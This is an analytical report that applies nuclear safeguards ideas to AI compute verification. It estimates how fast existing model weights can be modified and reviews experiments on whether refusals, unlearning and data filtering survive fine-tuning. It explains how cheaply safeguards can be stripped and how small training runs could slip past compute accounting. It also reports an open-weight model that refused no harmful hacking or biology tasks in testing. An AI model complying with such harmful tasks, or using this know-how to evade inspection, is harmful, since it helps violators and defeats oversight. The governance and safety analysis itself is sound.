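# How quickly existing AI model weights can be turned to dangerous use, and what this means for timeliness goals in compute verification

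## Conversion time and timeliness goals, from nuclear material to model weights

Compute verification is the proposed practice of checking how owners of AI chips use them. "Compute" means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the work those chips perform. If governments agreed to forbid some kinds of AI development, inspectors could count chips, visit data centres and compare the work each owner declares with the work its chips could have done. No international inspectorate does this today. Proposed designs borrow heavily from nuclear safeguards, the inspections and measurements that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons.

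To decide how often to inspect, the IAEA starts from an estimate of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the parts of a bomb. For AI, the corresponding time depends on what the violator already has. Training a capable model from scratch takes months, while someone who already has one only has to modify it. Many capable models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and thieves may obtain others. The time needed for modification therefore affects what inspectors could achieve by monitoring chips.

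### Quantity and time in nuclear safeguards

*Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009), a physics paper on reactor monitoring, quotes the IAEA's aim as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking declared material out of peaceful use, whether for weapons or for unknown purposes. Inspectors need numerical definitions of "timely" and "significant" to apply this aim.

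The current edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium. These amounts allow for processing losses, so they differ from critical masses. *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* (Moore, 2025) also rejects the common reading of them as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that halving the IAEA's plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, at a cost that makes any change politically contentious.

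Conversion time is the time a state needs to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built every plant it needs, has tested its processes on substitute materials, and has made, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, because inspectors cannot rule out that a state has made such preparations. The estimate excludes the time needed to transport the diverted material to the conversion plant, assemble the device, and complete any later steps.

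A timeliness goal is the target for how soon after a diversion inspectors should detect it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) lists these goals and states the principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The 2022 edition mentions the goals but does not list them. The goals apply by default, but the IAEA may set longer ones for a state in which it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

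| Starting material | Conversion time (2022 edition) | Detection goal (2001 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of these, unirradiated mixtures, scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

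The timeliness goals match the conversion times only loosely at the top of the table, where the goal for metal is longer than its conversion time. The conversion times are the same in both editions, which were published 21 years apart.

Inspectors look for diversion largely by checking accounts. For each area of a plant, the operator records the stock at the start of a period (PB), the additions (X), the removals (Y) and the stock at the end (PE). The IAEA calls the discrepancy "material unaccounted for":

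MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

For countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. For powders and liquids, measurement error produces some discrepancy even when nothing has been diverted. A state might exploit that error by removing small amounts over a long period, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion, or it might take a whole significant quantity at once, which is abrupt diversion. The timeliness goals concern abrupt diversion and determine how often inspectors return between closings of the accounts, yearly or otherwise, to check that no large amount is missing.

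Early detection may let other states intervene before the weapon exists, but only if detection and response together take less time than the violator needs to finish it. It may also deter violations, because a state that expects to be caught may never start. The IAEA counts deterrence among the purposes of safeguards but concedes that nobody can really quantify it.

### How developers make a language model

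A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow a given text. It does this using its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, stored as ordinary computer files. Anyone with a copy of these files and enough chips to run them can use the model and change it.

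Developers begin with random weights and train them in stages. Pretraining, usually the largest stage, uses trillions of tokens of text. At each step, the training software compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens and adjusts every weight slightly to make those tokens more likely. In its simplest form, a step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇L(*w*), where L measures the error on the current text, ∇L gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. The result, called a base model, has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but it mostly continues whatever text it receives.

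Post-training makes the base model useful. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a relatively small set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL suits tasks whose results a computer can check, such as whether a piece of code works. According to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, post-training typically needs much less compute than pretraining. It also runs on the same kinds of chip. A data centre fine-tuning a model for a forbidden purpose may contain the same equipment as one fine-tuning a model for customer service, whereas a workshop for casting bomb components looks different from a nuclear fuel plant.

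Developers also add safeguards, measures that keep the model from helping with harm (they share only a name with nuclear safeguards). They may filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They train the model to refuse certain requests, usually by fine-tuning and RL. They also monitor its use with separate programs on their own servers that flag or block suspicious conversations. Someone who runs the weights on other chips avoids this monitoring immediately. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so the new holder gets them too, but can edit them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for AI security, warns that a thief could remove the safeguards in the weights and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

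Refusal training and data filtering leave a violator with different amounts of work. A model trained to refuse may still have the ability its developer wants to withhold, in which case the violator only needs to undo the refusals. If filtering kept the model from learning the ability, or the model was never strong enough to have it, the violator has to add it, which may take more data, training and expertise, and may fail.

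### The compute–uranium analogy

Sastry and colleagues compare making a model to producing enriched uranium. Mills process ore into yellowcake, a crude oxide, and enrichment plants then raise the share of fissile uranium to a low or high level. Similarly, chip factories turn raw materials into chips, on which developers train a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, costly and potentially open to monitoring. Sastry and colleagues make one adjustment to the comparison. Because chips process the material, which is data, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

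On this reading, trained weights are like the output of an enrichment plant. Holding them resembles holding material close to weapon form, because the long and expensive part of the work is over. An AI version of the IAEA's table would sort violators by what they hold. A violator with a capable model that has been trained to refuse dangerous requests is roughly like a state with plutonium metal. One whose model lacks the dangerous ability, but could acquire it through further training, is closer to a state with irradiated fuel, which needs another stage of processing. One with chips but no weights is like a state with natural uranium and a hall of centrifuges.

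The comparison with nuclear material fails in one respect, because weights can be copied. Removing 8 kg of plutonium leaves 8 kg less in the store, which can show up in the accounts, whereas copying weights leaves the original in place. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. Krawec matched the physical inventory listing, an itemised account of the nuclear material at a facility, with a list of a data centre's chips, processors, memory, and networking and cooling equipment. Krawec considers the idea sound but hard to implement for now, because no international body has the power to demand such lists. Even if one did, the lists would reveal missing chips but not copied weights. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, therefore wants inspectors to check both that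 chips are not disappearing and that nobody is smuggling weights out on thumb drives.

Open-weight models widen the difference. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights. Information about bomb design also copies easily, but it has often proved insufficient for building a bomb because the builder still needs scarce material. With published weights, a person with moderate expertise in machine learning can bypass the compute needed for training. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that trained models are software, and that companies have commercial reasons to spread them widely. It also argues that the strategic value of AI is continuous, while that of a nuclear weapon is binary. This makes a "significant quantity" hard to define, because no single amount of compute separates a harmless model from a dangerous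 one.

Writers on compute verification have nevertheless needed some figure. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) assumed that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips for a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) left open whether inspectors should watch data centres with at least the equivalent of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. These figures suit a rule against training large new models. If the rule forbids modifying an existing model, the relevant amount of compute may be far smaller, and a lower significant quantity makes the inspectors' job harder for the reason Moore gives for plutonium.

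The nuclear analogy still works for chips, which are physical objects whose use inspectors can track. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes compute accounting as measuring how much AI compute a party uses and verifying that declared uses account for a high fraction of it, ideally all. Any compute use left unexplained corresponds to "material unaccounted for" in nuclear safeguards. Diversion here means using declared computing power for a forbidden purpose, which can happen without any chip leaving the building.

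### Conversion time for a model

For AI, conversion time is how long it takes someone who already has weights and chips to produce a model that can do the forbidden thing. It is the middle of a longer path from decision to harm, which has five parts: obtaining the weights, preparing data or practice tasks, training, building the surrounding tools, and carrying out the harmful act. These parts may overlap, and they leave very different traces in a record of compute use.

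A violator can download the weights if the model is open or steal them if it is not. Both involve moving a large file over a network or on a storage device, which takes almost no computation, so a system that monitors chips will not detect either one. Training a model from scratch requires a large cluster for months, so compute verification has its best chance of detecting a violator who does that.

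Preparation is mostly human work. Fine-tuning needs examples of the desired behaviour, and RL needs tasks and a reliable way to score the attempts. In some fields, reliable scoring is harder to obtain than the chips. A violator may use another model to write the examples or test the tasks, which takes compute but looks like ordinary customer use.

Training is the part most likely to show up in the accounts, provided the run is large enough to stand out from ordinary work and measurement error. How long it takes is also partly the violator's choice, because a training run can often use more chips to finish sooner. Plutonium conversion times depend on chemistry and metallurgy, and the IAEA gives one range for each form of material. By contrast, a training job that occupies 1,000 chips for ten days would occupy 10,000 chips for about one day, if the software could spread the work perfectly.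 The gain is smaller in practice, particularly for RL, which has to wait for the model to finish its attempts. Even so, an AI timeliness goal makes sense only with an assumption about how many chips the violator has.

A model by itself only produces text or other output, so a violator who wants it to act also needs software that lets it run programs, search for information, keep notes over a long task or send instructions to other machines. Engineers can write and test this software with modest amounts of compute, and much of it is already available for legitimate purposes.

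The compute needed for the harmful act itself varies with the kind of harm. In a biological attack, the model might give advice, but acquiring materials and doing the laboratory work happen outside data centres. A campaign of cyberattacks may keep many copies of the model running for weeks, which takes substantial computing power, but inspectors would still struggle to pick it out. Running models for users, known as inference, already accounts for most AI compute according to Sastry and colleagues, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls monitoring inference difficult because it would have to cover every instance.

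How much of this path a timeliness goal should count depends on a convention. The IAEA's is strict, because it assumes that the state prepared everything in advance and starts the clock when the material leaves its declared use. A violator in AI can also prepare in advance, by collecting data, building tools and rehearsing on a small, permitted model for months before diverting any computing. By then they may have had the weights for a year. On the IAEA's assumptions, a model's conversion time is only the length of the training run. It excludes the time needed to carry out the attack, just as the nuclear figure excludes transport and assembly, although in both cases that time may be what gives others a chance to intervene.

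Discussions of AI agreements also use another measure, breakout time. In the nuclear case, this is the minimum time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It ends when the uranium has been enriched, whereas conversion time continues until the metal components are finished and includes enrichment only if the state starts from low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, uses as its model the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year from a bomb. The essay proposes that an AI pause should keep a skilled and well-funded team at least two to three years away from gravely dangerous capabilities, partly by destroying the weights of the strongest models. Teams would then have to start from weaker models, though the best open-weight model already in circulation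 would still be available to them. If that model has the dangerous capabilities, or nearly has them, breakout time becomes the same as conversion time.

Breakout time may also shrink while an agreement is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between two rival powers, one of them six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months, because Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months even while both sides comply. Gan presents these numbers, which rest on assumed rates of progress, as an illustration. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, since the same secret project finishes sooner with more chips. The IAEA published the same conversion times in 2022 as in 2001, but an inspectorate for AI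 would have to keep revising its own.

In Gan's model, each government has months to discover a secret advance and respond to it. A violator who only modifies existing weights may leave far less time. If the training takes weeks, frequent inspections or continuous monitoring could still detect it while it is under way. If it takes hours, the violator may have the finished model before anyone checks how the compute was used, and would keep the new weights even if the diversion were then stopped. It is unclear what a timeliness goal on compute can achieve in that case.

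## The arithmetic of modifying a model compared with training one

Whether a change to an existing model takes hours or months depends first on how much computation it needs. Researchers estimate this from the number of weights the model uses per token and the number of tokens it processes.

To generate text, a model multiplies its weights by numbers that represent the text so far and adds up the results. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Training costs about three times as much. The software runs the model over the text, again at 2 FLOP, and then works backwards to find how each weight affected the error, which takes about 4 more. With N weights in use and D tokens:

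Generating text ≈ 2 × N × D FLOP

Training ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP

N is often much smaller than the model's total number of weights, because most of the largest open-weight models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts. The weights a token passes through are called active parameters ("parameter" is another word for weight). The number of active parameters determines the amount of arithmetic, while the total number of parameters determines how much memory the model occupies.

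These rules are good enough for rough planning, though they ignore the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which takes a lot of compute in very long texts. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied similar formulas to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours of training, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek had reported.

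### A worked example

GLM-5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and Tsinghua University. According to its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), it has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and its developers trained the base model on 28.5 trillion tokens.

Suppose someone has 64 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Real jobs run below the peak, so this example assumes 40% of it for training and 10% for generating text. Generating text is less efficient because the model produces each answer one token at a time, and the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory.

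Repeating the pretraining would take 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion, or 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The 64 chips would need 8.6 years. Fine-tuning the finished model on 300 million tokens would take 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP, about 95,000 times less, and the same chips would finish in 47 minutes.

RL uses compute in two steps, generating attempts and training on them. For 10 billion generated tokens, generation takes 8 × 10^20 FLOP and 35 hours, and training takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP and 26 hours, for a total of about 2.6 days. Generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic but more than half of the time.

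The token counts of 300 million and 10 billion are illustrative, and the times scale in proportion to them. The table also includes continued pretraining, in which developers resume the first stage of training on new text. The table's last column assumes that the work spreads perfectly over 16 times as many chips.

| Job on a model with 40 billion active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | 64 H100s | 1,024 H100s |
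|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30 million | 7.2 × 10^18 | 5 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Fine-tuning | 300 million | 7.2 × 10^19 | 47 minutes | 3 minutes |
| RL | 1 billion | 3.2 × 10^20 | 6 hours | 23 minutes |
| RL | 10 billion | 3.2 × 10^21 | 2.6 days | 4 hours |
| RL | 100 billion | 3.2 × 10^22 | 26 days | 1.6 days |
| RL | 2 trillion | 6.4 × 10^23 | 1.4 years | 32 days |
| Continued pretraining | 20 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 2.2 days | 3 hours |
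| Continued pretraining | 944 billion | 2.3 × 10^23 | 104 days | 6.5 days |
| Full pretraining | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 8.6 years | 6.4 months |

The two rows on continued pretraining use real token counts, and they show that the size of a job is hard to infer from its purpose. Both developers were adapting an existing model to use the same method of handling long texts, which needs less compute. DeepSeek used 944 billion tokens for the main stage, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The GLM-5 team used 20 billion and found that this was enough to match the original model.

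The rates of chip use assumed here are on the high side. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pretraining and fine-tuning. For RL, it assumes 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. At 15%, the fine-tuning job takes about two hours instead of 47 minutes. The RL job takes 12 days if the chips average 5% over the whole run, and nearly two months at 1%. The RL estimate is therefore much less certain than the fine-tuning one.

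Cost does little to limit the small jobs. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assumed, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning example costs roughly $75 to $150, the RL example $6,000 to $12,000, and pretraining $7 million to $14 million.

### Memory and low-rank adaptation

The 47-minute job would not fit on those 64 chips in its ordinary form. GLM-5's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. During training, the software also keeps two running averages for every weight, which smooth out the adjustments from one step to the next. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) says that the weights and averages together need three times the memory of the weights alone, or about 4.5 terabytes here. The adjustments need another 1.5 terabytes, bringing the total to about 6, while 64 H100s with 80 gigabytes each hold 5.1. Many training systems store the averages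 at higher precision and need even more memory. The holder would have to find more chips or move some of the data to slower memory.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. To modify a matrix, LoRA trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. If the original has *m* rows and *n* columns, the thin matrices together hold *r* × (*m* + *n*) numbers, where *r*, the rank, is small. A 10,000 by 10,000 matrix has 100 million entries, but with a rank of 10, LoRA trains only 200,000 numbers.

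*LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported 10,000 times fewer trainable weights on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, but only a threefold cut in memory. Memory fell less because the chips must still hold the fixed weights, even though they no longer need running averages for them. For GLM-5, those weights alone would fill 19 H100s. LoRA cuts arithmetic much less than memory, by perhaps a third, because every token still passes through all the active weights.

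Several groups have used the method on very large models. Mind Lab ran RL on Kimi K2, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters, using 64 H800 chips, according to BestHub's *How Mind Lab Trained a Trillion‑Parameter Agentic Memory*. XYZ Labs' *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models* describes software meant to fit such a run on one machine with eight newer chips. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running language models, applied low-rank RL to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 and raised its score on a school mathematics contest from 43.3% to 76.7% in 12 hours. Weaker models had passed 70% on that contest more than a year earlier, so the run probably improved K3's use of ability it already had.

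It is less clear whether a low-rank change is as good as a full one. Thinking Machines, a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, finds the two equivalent for RL, even at small ranks. A review, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), also calls the low-rank method surprisingly competitive for RL. One reason may be that the score on each attempt carries little information, so the model has little to store. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weights with very different structures, so models with equal test scores may still behave differently elsewhere.

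### Failed runs, data and slow tasks

The formulas cover one successful run, but developers rarely succeed on the first attempt. The Allen Institute for AI spent about nine days post-training its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model (*Olmo 3*, 2025). It ran each stage several times because the best settings differ between base models. For fine-tuning, it tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Another stage needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

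The overhead is larger at company level. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer, over roughly the following year. If a violator needed experiments in the same proportion, the 2.6-day RL example would take 11 to 27 days. That probably overstates the time needed, because company budgets also cover open-ended research and models that are never released, and a violator could copy a published recipe.

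Rehearsal on a smaller model would also help. It is comparable to the tests that the IAEA assumes a state has already run on its processes using substitute materials. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) predicted the results of a 100,000 chip-hour run from its early stages. The prediction followed a study that used over 400,000 chip-hours, mostly to compare methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. But the paper also found that some methods that look best in small runs do worse in large ones.

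The formulas also leave out the work of producing good data. DeepSeek attributed essentially all the gains from post-training in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) to better tasks and practice environments, and none to new algorithms. For V3.2 it had built more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. An outside team can achieve something with much less. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute adapted two open DeepSeek models to operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and logistics, with about 10,000 fine-tuning examples. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the smaller model's score on one difficult test from 34% to 49%. With more pretraining on the subject before fine-tuning, the score reached 59%. The examples taught the model how to answer, but it needed the extra pretraining to gain more of the underlying knowledge.

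The same project shows how much engineers can speed up a run. With the published recipe, the larger model (1.6 trillion parameters) used only 11.67% of the chips' peak capacity, and communication between chips took up about half of the working time. Fixing that kind of problem can take specialists months, although an AI agent did some of the tuning here. The team raised the figure to 34.22%, so an otherwise identical run would finish in just over a third of the time.

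In reinforcement learning (RL), the time a model takes to attempt practice tasks sets a minimum training time that more chips cannot remove. In RL for long programming jobs, a single attempt may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, and the model must produce them one after another. LMSYS measured about 113 tokens per second for Kimi K3 handling one request at a time, before further speed-ups. At that rate, an attempt of 200,000 tokens takes about half an hour, not counting time spent running programs or waiting for results. A hundred consecutive rounds would take about two days, however many chips were used. Developers can shorten this by letting training continue while slow attempts finish, as the GLM-5 team did, but the model then learns partly from attempts by older versions of itself, which can make training unstable.

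### The growing share of reinforcement learning

All this suggests that modifying a model takes little compute, but leading developers have been using more and more compute for it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 chip-hours for post-training out of a total of 2.788 million, or 0.2%. A year later, DeepSeek's post-training compute budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of the compute used for pretraining. For comparison, 10% of V3's pretraining compute would be about 270,000 chip-hours, or six months on 64 chips.

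Figures for the compute used in RL in 2025 vary widely. RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 H800-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. That would cost about $200,000 at $2 an hour. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had cited a much higher estimate for the related DeepSeek-R1, of 2 trillion generated tokens and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of pretraining compute. Even at full 16-bit speed, 100,000 H800-hours supply only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the estimate looks too high unless R1 needed far more RL than R1-Zero. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours of RL, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its very large base model.

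Cursor, a US company that makes programming software, built its Composer 2 from the open-weight Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on mostly code, followed by large-scale RL that updated all the weights. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported a company vice-president as saying that Cursor's own training supplied roughly three quarters of the total compute and the base model the rest. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85% for Composer 2.5, which came two months later and used the same base.

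The training formula gives a rough FLOP count for that quarter. Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, had the same number of active parameters and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). The base model therefore took at least 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Cursor's shares refer to FLOP, it added at least 9 × 10^24 for Composer 2, more than the entire pretraining of GLM-5. On the example's 64 chips, this modification would take over 11 years.

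Cursor had a commercial reason to spend so much, and its results do not show that a smaller run would have failed. They do suggest that the spending made the model more capable, rather than only changing its style. During RL, the model improved both its average score and its chance of solving a task at least once in several attempts. If RL had only made it choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, its chance of solving a task at least once should have stayed roughly flat.

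SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on one base model, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone. OpenAI used ten times as much compute on o3 as on o1, which Epoch AI takes to mean reinforcement learning compute.

Such increases seem to bring diminishing returns. The philosopher Toby Ord read OpenAI's published charts as showing that 100 times more RL raised o1's score on a mathematics contest from about 33% to 66%. In the worked example, a hundredfold increase would turn 2.6 days into more than eight months. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) considers this evidence thin and points out that better algorithms can get more out of the same compute. RL's share of compute also doesn't have to keep rising. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) used a simplified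 mathematical model of the whole process and found that pretraining should still get the largest share, and that the best share for RL first rises with the total budget and then falls.

### Which changes are large enough to notice

A data centre with 1,000 H100s, the lowest monitoring threshold considered in earlier proposals, supplies 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. The fine-tuning example would use 51 of them, or 0.007%. The RL example would use about 3,900, or 0.5%. An inspectorate that could account for 99% of the centre's work might miss either one. Llama-Nemotron's RL run would take 19% of the month's capacity, which would be hard to explain as measurement error. Cursor's additions to Kimi K2.5, at the same 40% rate of use, would occupy the whole centre for almost nine months.

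Changing how a model responds, including whether it refuses, takes little compute because it adds no new ability. Training a model in one narrow skill also usually takes little compute, provided the base model is strong and a computer can score the attempts. The modifications that are becoming large enough to notice are those that use many long tasks to train a model well beyond its base's ability across a broad field, such as software engineering.

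A violator can sometimes avoid the large training job by training on the outputs of a model that has already been through it. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was trained on worked solutions generated by OpenAI's o3-mini, and its RL then took less than 10^20 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The example's 64 chips could do that much computation in a few hours, even at 10% of their peak. Models trained this way tend to be more brittle than their test scores suggest, but that may not matter to a violator with one narrow purpose.

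## Experiments on whether safeguards survive changes to the weights

A safeguard in published weights only helps if it survives the changes a new holder makes. Experiments since 2023 have found that when a model has a dangerous ability but refuses to use it, anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the refusals. Researchers have also measured how much training it takes to give a model a dangerous ability that its developer kept out or later removed.

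Some released models comply with harmful requests without any changes to their weights. SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, tested GLM-5.2, a later version of GLM-5, on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from the US company Anthropic, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Because GLM-5.2 did not refuse, its conversion time is zero for any harmful task it can already do.

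### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove an ability from a finished model while keeping the rest. Such training may hide knowledge without erasing it. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has, so a little more fine-tuning can bring them back.

Tamper-resistant training simulates an attacker during training, aiming to make safeguards survive later changes to the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applied this approach to restrictions on weapons knowledge and to refusals of harmful requests. It described its method as the first to withstand the stress tests it used, and concluded that progress on the problem was feasible.

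Other researchers then tested the method and got worse results. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluations by Qi and colleagues in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025 both found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. It also made the models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Reviewing the field, O'Brien and colleagues found that attackers could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still gave several hundred steps as the limit for the best tamper-resistant unlearning.

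Some of these defences fail even when nobody is attacking them. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. At first it roughly matched the best methods they tried at suppressing this knowledge, but it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text. A company fine-tuning such a model on its own documents could remove the defence without noticing.

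Evidence that a safeguard is durable depends on the attacks used to test it, and researchers have used very different ones. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation, and offers a common set of tests, which it ran on 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests. OpenAI is an exception, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes OpenAI's finding that hostile fine-tuning did not bring its gpt-oss models up to the company's threshold for high capability. The same report considers the real-world effectiveness of such safeguards a key gap in the evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from November, is more definite, stating that current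 off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against at least some of the changes that someone with the weights can make.

### Filtering the training data

If training cannot reliably remove knowledge from a finished model, a developer can try to keep the model from acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text, and for the others they first removed documents related to biological threats.

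The filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. The strict version removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version ran the final stage's flagged documents through a small classifier trained to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology, and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute for training.

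The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on facts that are harmless in themselves but indicate knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not fall.

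The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defences. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge. A different attack, which alters a model's internal signals while it answers, raised scores on the ordinary multiple-choice questions but not in the second format. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this attack taught the models to guess better.

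The researchers also tried to strengthen the defence by adding documents with false information about biological threats. This failed, and in many cases it raised the filtered models' scores. The biology-style text may have made the models better at exploiting weaknesses in the questions.

A more basic limitation of filtering is that it doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Someone who has the weights and the relevant documents can therefore let the model search the documents without training it further. Circuit breaking blocked this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person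 who can find the documents can also read them, so a model that depends on them may add little. That is more reassuring for isolated facts than for tasks where the model has to combine many papers or correct a user's mistakes, and multiple-choice questions don't measure those abilities.

The results also may not apply to other kinds of harm. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Their models were also weak by current standards. The models had no training in following instructions, and the researchers stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the public version of the test.

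### Biological design models trained without virus data

Biologists also use models trained directly on protein or genome sequences rather than on text. These models can predict how a mutation will affect a protein, or propose new sequences. Developers usually release them with open weights, and the main safeguard has been filtering the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data.

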